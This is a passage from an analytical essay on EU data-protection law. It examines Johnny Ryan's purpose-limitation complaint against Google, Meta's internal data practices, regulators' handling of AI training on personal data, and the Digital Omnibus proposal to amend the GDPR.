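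The Commission named Google a gatekeeper in September 2023, for services including Search, Maps, YouTube, Android and Chrome. The obligations that come with that status have applied since 7 March 2024, according to The Paypers' *European Commission proposes measures requiring Google to share search data under DMA*. Google therefore needs consent before it combines a person's YouTube history with their Maps data, even if it describes the purpose precisely.

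This is close to the ring fence that Brave said the GDPR already required. Google could argue that the EU would hardly have needed the new rule if the GDPR already contained one. Ryan could reply that the EU needed it because nobody had enforced the GDPR. Both explanations are plausible, though the wording of the GDPR favours Google's.

The DMA doesn't give Ryan the list he asked for. Its ban on combining data from different services without consent doesn't require Google to disclose what it does with YouTube data inside YouTube. And if Google asks for consent to link services in order to "personalise" them, Ryan can object to that word as he did in 2020.

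There is no evidence that Ryan's complaint influenced Article 5(2) of the DMA, but the ICCL did lobby on the law after the Commission proposed it in December 2020. It warned of loopholes in the rules on data use and worked with members of the European Parliament to fix what it saw as a flaw.

In 2026 the Commission proposed a different remedy under the same law, requiring Google to share search data, including queries and clicks, with rival search engines. This might weaken the "cascading monopoly" that Ryan described to the competition authorities, but it would do so by giving rivals more data rather than limiting Google's. The remedy is awkward for Ryan as a privacy campaigner, because his other complaint is that Google sends data to too many companies.

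### Evidence from inside Meta

In November 2022 Ryan wrote to the Commission on behalf of the ICCL with the kind of evidence his Google complaint had lacked. A California court had unsealed thousands of pages from a long-running case against Meta, including testimony from its engineers. Ryan said the documents revealed "a data free-for-all inside Meta", almost the same phrase he had used about Google.

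The court had appointed a special master, an independent official, to oversee the information Meta gave the plaintiffs. In December 2021 he ordered the company to describe the main purposes of 149 internal data systems and to name the business units that used each. Meta's lawyers replied with a 36-page table in which they answered 149 times that the company "has not previously compiled" this information. The special master then suggested that somebody must have a diagram of where the data was stored. A Meta engineer replied that such diagrams were rare and that "the code is its own design document often".

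Another engineer discussed 55 systems that might hold the plaintiffs' data. Each had a team responsible for it, but even those engineers "may not know all of the ways" other teams used their system. Meanwhile, Meta had restricted the identifiers it gave to outside app developers to make it hard for them to merge data from several apps. Ryan points out this contrast, which suggests that Meta could build barriers when it wanted to.

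Ryan's conclusions go somewhat further than the documents. He writes that Meta "by its own admission" does not know what its systems do with people's data, but its lawyers said it had not compiled the descriptions. Meta was fighting a demand for documents, so it had good reason to stress how much work compliance would take. Ryan also says Meta may never be able to account for its data, but the testimony shows only that it had not managed to do so by 2022.

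Even so, this is much stronger evidence of a free-for-all than a privacy policy with broad headings. The record of processing that Article 30 requires doesn't have to be organised by computer system, so Meta could have had one and still been unable to complete the table. But if the engineers responsible for a system don't know how other teams use it, the record is unlikely to be accurate.

This casts doubt on Naik's assumption that Google already had its purposes on file, though it doesn't prove anything about Google, which has different systems and may control them better. If Google's records were as incomplete as Meta's appear to have been, a full answer would have required a long internal investigation, and Google would have had a more serious legal problem than a vague privacy policy.

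Ryan asked the Commission to obtain from Meta a "complete and granular list of each data processing purpose", essentially what he had asked Google for in 2020. He suggested getting Meta's Article 30 record through the DPC or directly from the company. The DPC could also demand Google's Article 30 record, which would be a much better test of Ryan's suspicions than anything he could compile from public documents.

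## What the argument means for training AI on personal data

Two of the purposes Ryan objected to in his 2020 complaint, "develop new services" and "maintain and improve our services", are broad enough to include training AI models, though the complaint was not about such training. If those purposes are valid, Google can collect data to run a video site and later use it to build a chatbot, without having mentioned chatbots. If they are too vague, Google needs a better justification for each new model.

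Google now openly puts the training of Gemini, its AI assistant, under these headings. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists eight uses of people's data, very close to the seven that Ryan received in 2020. Below the list, Google adds that all eight, including the one it once illustrated with Picasa, also apply to its generative AI models and other machine-learning systems.

The notice is still a better answer than the one Ryan got. Google gives EU users a legal basis for each purpose: a contract for answering their questions, legitimate interests for improving and developing models, and consent for training on their voice recordings. It gives "training new models to handle these requests" as an example of development, and says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads. But it groups prompts, uploaded files, device data, location and subscription details together, and applies most of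 the purposes to the whole group. Ryan's solicitor had asked for the purposes of each category of data, which Gemini users still can't find in the notice.

In a separate line of its main privacy policy, Google says it uses "publicly available information to help train Google's AI models". That line doesn't cover private emails or viewing histories. The wording is from the version dated 16 October 2026, as recorded by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to such documents.

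### Answering a question and training a model

When someone asks Gemini to find a flight confirmation in Gmail, Gemini reads the email and uses it in the answer. This doesn't change the model, so the email has no effect on what Gemini tells anyone else. In training, Google runs data through a model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it, so the data can influence the answers that every user gets. People ask Google to look things up in their email, as they do when they search for "my dentist appointment", but few ask it to train a model on their email.

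But data that Gemini fetches for an answer can end up in training. If the "Keep activity" setting is on, Google trains on people's saved chats and on what they share in them. If someone shares a picture from Google Photos with Gemini while the setting is on, Google can also use the picture to improve its services, with the help of human reviewers. According to ConductAtlas, Google changed the notice in March 2026 to disclose that it can use data from connected Google apps to train generative models. Google has publicly denied training Gemini directly on people's Gmail inboxes. That denial can be true even if Google trains on an email that Gemini retrieved for a chat.

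If people turn off "Keep activity", Google won't train on their future chats unless they send feedback. But Gemini then can't connect to Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, so anyone who wants Gemini to search their email has to leave on the setting that permits training. Ryan objected to this kind of bundling in 2020, when he wrote about "conflated consent". Google can reply that it relies on legitimate interests here, so the rules on consent don't apply, and that people can also object through a form in its Help Centre. Even so, a regulator weighing Google's interests against a user's would probably ask why the same setting has to control both email access and training.

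### A viewing history as training data

Suppose that a man watched dozens of YouTube videos about living with diabetes in early 2020, and that Google now wants to train a general-purpose chatbot on viewing histories like his. Did Google specify training as a purpose when it collected the data?

Google told users at the time that it might use YouTube history for "more personalised experiences" across its services. A chatbot that answers other people's questions doesn't personalise anything for the person whose history trained it, so Google would have to rely on a different purpose, developing or improving services. EU regulators had already cited nearly identical wording about new services as an example of poor practice. Ryan's argument is strongest here. If he is right, training a chatbot was never a specified purpose for this data, and Google can't make it one by rewriting a notice in 2026.

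The answer is different if Google uses the same history to train the system that recommends YouTube videos. Most people who see a list of suggestions understand that it depends on what they and others have watched. "AI training" is too broad to usefully describe a purpose, since it could mean training either of these systems or a spell-checker.

If the chatbot was not among the original purposes, Google needs the man's consent or has to show that the new use is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) makes a company consider the link between the purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, what the new use might do to people, and what safeguards it has. The link is weak here, because he watched the videos for information and Google would be building a different product. The data may also be sensitive, since his history suggests that he has diabetes, though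 he might be looking after a relative. But Google could remove account identifiers and mix his history with millions of others, and a model trained on that data would be unlikely to reveal anything about him. A regulator could reasonably decide this case either way.

Training a general chatbot on private emails would be much harder to justify, and would probably fail the compatibility test unless the safeguards were exceptionally good. Language models learn to produce text, and they sometimes memorise rare passages, such as an address or a phone number. Emails also contain information about other people, who may not have a Google account and may never have read Google's notices.

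Google might try to avoid the test by calling the training scientific research or statistics, since the GDPR treats further use for those purposes as compatible, subject to safeguards. Some AI development is research, but it would be hard to describe routine training for a commercial assistant that way. If such training did qualify, purpose limitation would hardly restrict AI companies.

Google also needs a legal basis for the training. Recital 50, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, suggests that a compatible use can rely on the basis for the original collection, but Google claims legitimate interests for Gemini instead. Its interest in building better models is real, but it would also need to show that it can't reasonably achieve the same result with less personal data, and that the man's rights don't outweigh its interest. If his history counts as health data, legitimate interests aren't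 enough, because Article 9 would generally require his explicit consent.

A company can answer much of Ryan's argument by announcing the training beforehand, describing it specifically and letting people object before it starts. Article 13 already requires notice before a company uses data for a new purpose. Ryan's objection to vague purposes mostly doesn't apply to data that people provide after a clear announcement. For older data, the announcement helps the company argue that training is compatible with the original purpose and that the balance of interests is fair, but it doesn't change the purposes the company specified when it collected the data.

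According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, the right to object becomes "largely theoretical" once data is in a trained model, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution. A company can partly help someone who objects late by leaving their data out of its next model, but the existing model may stay in use for months or years.

### What the regulators have examined

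The EDPB adopted an opinion on AI models in December 2024, at the DPC's request. It accepted that a company may be able to rely on legitimate interests to train a model if it passes the usual three-part test. It also considered that people don't reasonably expect training merely because a company has met its duties to inform them. An unconditional right to opt out before training begins would count in the company's favour.

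The EDPB expressly left compatibility under Article 6(4) out of its analysis. Regulators therefore have detailed guidance on whether a company may rely on legitimate interests to train on personal data, but much less on whether it may reuse data it collected for another purpose. Under the EDPB's opinion, a regulator could order a company that used data unlawfully to delete that data or, if necessary and proportionate, the model.

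The first big test was Meta's plan to train models on the public posts and comments of adults on Facebook and Instagram. Meta paused the plan in June 2024 after the DPC asked it to, then went ahead in May 2025 with clearer notices, a simpler objection form and more time to submit it. Meta excluded private messages between friends and family. The DPC reviewed the plans as a supervisor, asked for changes and told the company to report back, but it did not rule that the training was lawful.

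In May 2025, in urgent proceedings, Germany's Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on data from Facebook and Instagram. It found on a preliminary examination that legitimate interests could cover the training. It also thought that putting data from both services into one training set did not breach the Digital Markets Act's ban on combining data, because Meta was not linking a particular person's data across the two. If other courts agree, that ban would do little to stop a company from training one model on data from all its services, and Ryan would need to rely even more on purpose limitation.

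LinkedIn began to train models on EU members' profiles and public posts in November 2025, again after discussions with the DPC. It relies on legitimate interests and lets members opt out, but opting out does not affect training that has already taken place. It does not use private messages. Meta and LinkedIn both train on posts that people wrote years before they heard of the companies' plans. Using a public post is easier to defend than using an email, because the post's author knew that strangers could read it, but that does not mean the author expected it to help build a language model.

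In September 2024, the DPC opened an inquiry into whether Google carried out an impact assessment before using Europeans' personal data to develop PaLM 2, a language model that Google has since replaced with Gemini. Article 35 requires such an assessment when a use of data is likely to create a high risk for people. Failing to carry out a required assessment would be a breach even if the training was otherwise lawful. There is no known published decision. The inquiry isn't about purpose limitation, but an impact assessment has to describe the purposes of the processing, so the DPC may learn how specifically Google had defined them.

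In April 2025, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened an inquiry into how the social network X used Europeans' publicly accessible posts to develop Grok, a family of AI models. The inquiry covers purpose limitation, as well as lawfulness and transparency. By the end of 2025, X had answered several rounds of questions and the DPC was still gathering information.

A decision on Grok could settle whether a company may build a product using posts that people wrote for other readers. It might not settle Ryan's complaint, because the DPC's inquiry into X is about posts that anyone could read, whereas much of the data that worried Ryan was private. If the DPC found that X's use of public posts was incompatible with their original purpose, Google would find it very difficult to defend training on private data. A finding in X's favour would leave open whether Google could do so.

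### The dispute over changing the law

Ryan himself connected the complaint to AI in November 2025. In *The EU has let US tech giants run riot*, he and Georg Riekeles of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, argued against the European Commission's leaked plans to loosen the GDPR (Riekeles and Ryan, 2025). They wrote that the change would let Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft "legitimise years of ill-gotten data gains" and put European competitors permanently out of reach.

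Riekeles and Ryan extend Ryan's older theory of the "cascading monopoly" to AI. A company that ignored purpose limitation for years now has a stock of data that a new competitor can't match. If the EU then makes it easier to train AI on that stock, the company carries its advantage into the next market. They want the EU to enforce the existing law instead, and say that enforcing purpose limitation alone "would effectively break up every giant US tech firm".

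The point about old data is a good one even if the companies didn't break the law in every case. A rule that lets everyone train on the data they hold helps those with the most data most. But "ill-gotten" needs proof for each company and each kind of data. The DPC's 2026 finding that Google processed location data unlawfully supports the word for that data over a limited period. The claim about a break-up is much too strong, for the same reasons as Brave's 2020 claim about ring-fencing.

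Riekeles and Ryan also point to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, which they say succeeded under stricter rules than Europe's. This is weak evidence because the Chinese rules they mention are checks before a company releases a model. DeepSeek's success under those rules doesn't show how much limits on reusing personal data would hinder AI companies.

The Commission published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025, a day after the article appeared. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025) attributes it to concerns about over-regulation and overlapping or conflicting rules. According to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission expects the whole package to save €5 billion by 2029. The proposal would add a new Article 88c to the GDPR to confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests when they develop or operate AI systems.

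Industry's case for an express rule is mostly about legal certainty. Companies already rely on legitimate interests for training, but national regulators and courts could disagree about whether the law allows it. Such a rule would give them all the same starting point. Consent is also impractical for much of the data, because a developer that trains on public web pages usually can't contact everyone the pages mention. That is a fair argument for text from the open web, but it is less persuasive for Google's own users, whom Google can contact.

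EU governments changed their minds about Article 88c several times. In April 2026 they rejected it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A draft of 21 May restored language on legitimate interests, according to Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* (2026). In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) described a compromise that left most of the idea to recitals and EDPB guidance. On 21 October, the governments agreed on a negotiating position that includes a full article on AI, now numbered 88bis.

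Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads the new article as confirming existing practice. Companies could train on the basis of legitimate interests but would still have to weigh those interests against people's rights, and people could object. Sensitive data would be allowed only if its presence was incidental. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Google might call the diabetes videos in a mass of viewing histories incidental, but that is hard to defend when viewing histories routinely reveal people's health.

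The privacy group noyb reads the article very differently. Its *AI* (2026) argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail and that the promised safeguards only repeat existing duties. Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner who is noyb's best-known member, says Google, Meta and Microsoft could use everything they have collected "with almost no limits".

Schrems's warning probably goes too far, at least as to the text of the law. Article 88bis deals with the legal basis for training, and purpose limitation is a separate requirement. A company with a legal basis would still have to show that training was a specified purpose or is compatible with one. Ryan's argument would therefore still apply, but it might become harder to win in practice, because a company could say that people should expect AI training once the law expressly provides for it. The EU's data protection authorities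 responded to the Commission's version by accepting legitimate interests as a basis but asking for stronger safeguards, according to SealMetrics' *AI Act amendments*.

The change is not yet law, although the part of the package that delays deadlines in the EU's AI Act has been in force since July 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' position (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI article, which may also be true, since Germany objected mainly to other parts of the package. The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and only then can it start negotiations with the governments and the Commission. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (GDPR-OMNIBUS, *Data Privacy Ranking*), and their political groups still disagreed widely in October (Ströbele Romero, 2026,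 *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*).

The governments also want to make it easier for companies to refuse access requests that are unfounded or excessive. Cornelißen notes that their announcement doesn't specify how far this would go. Ryan's complaint began with an access request about every Google service, which Google might have been able to refuse under a broad version of the new rule.
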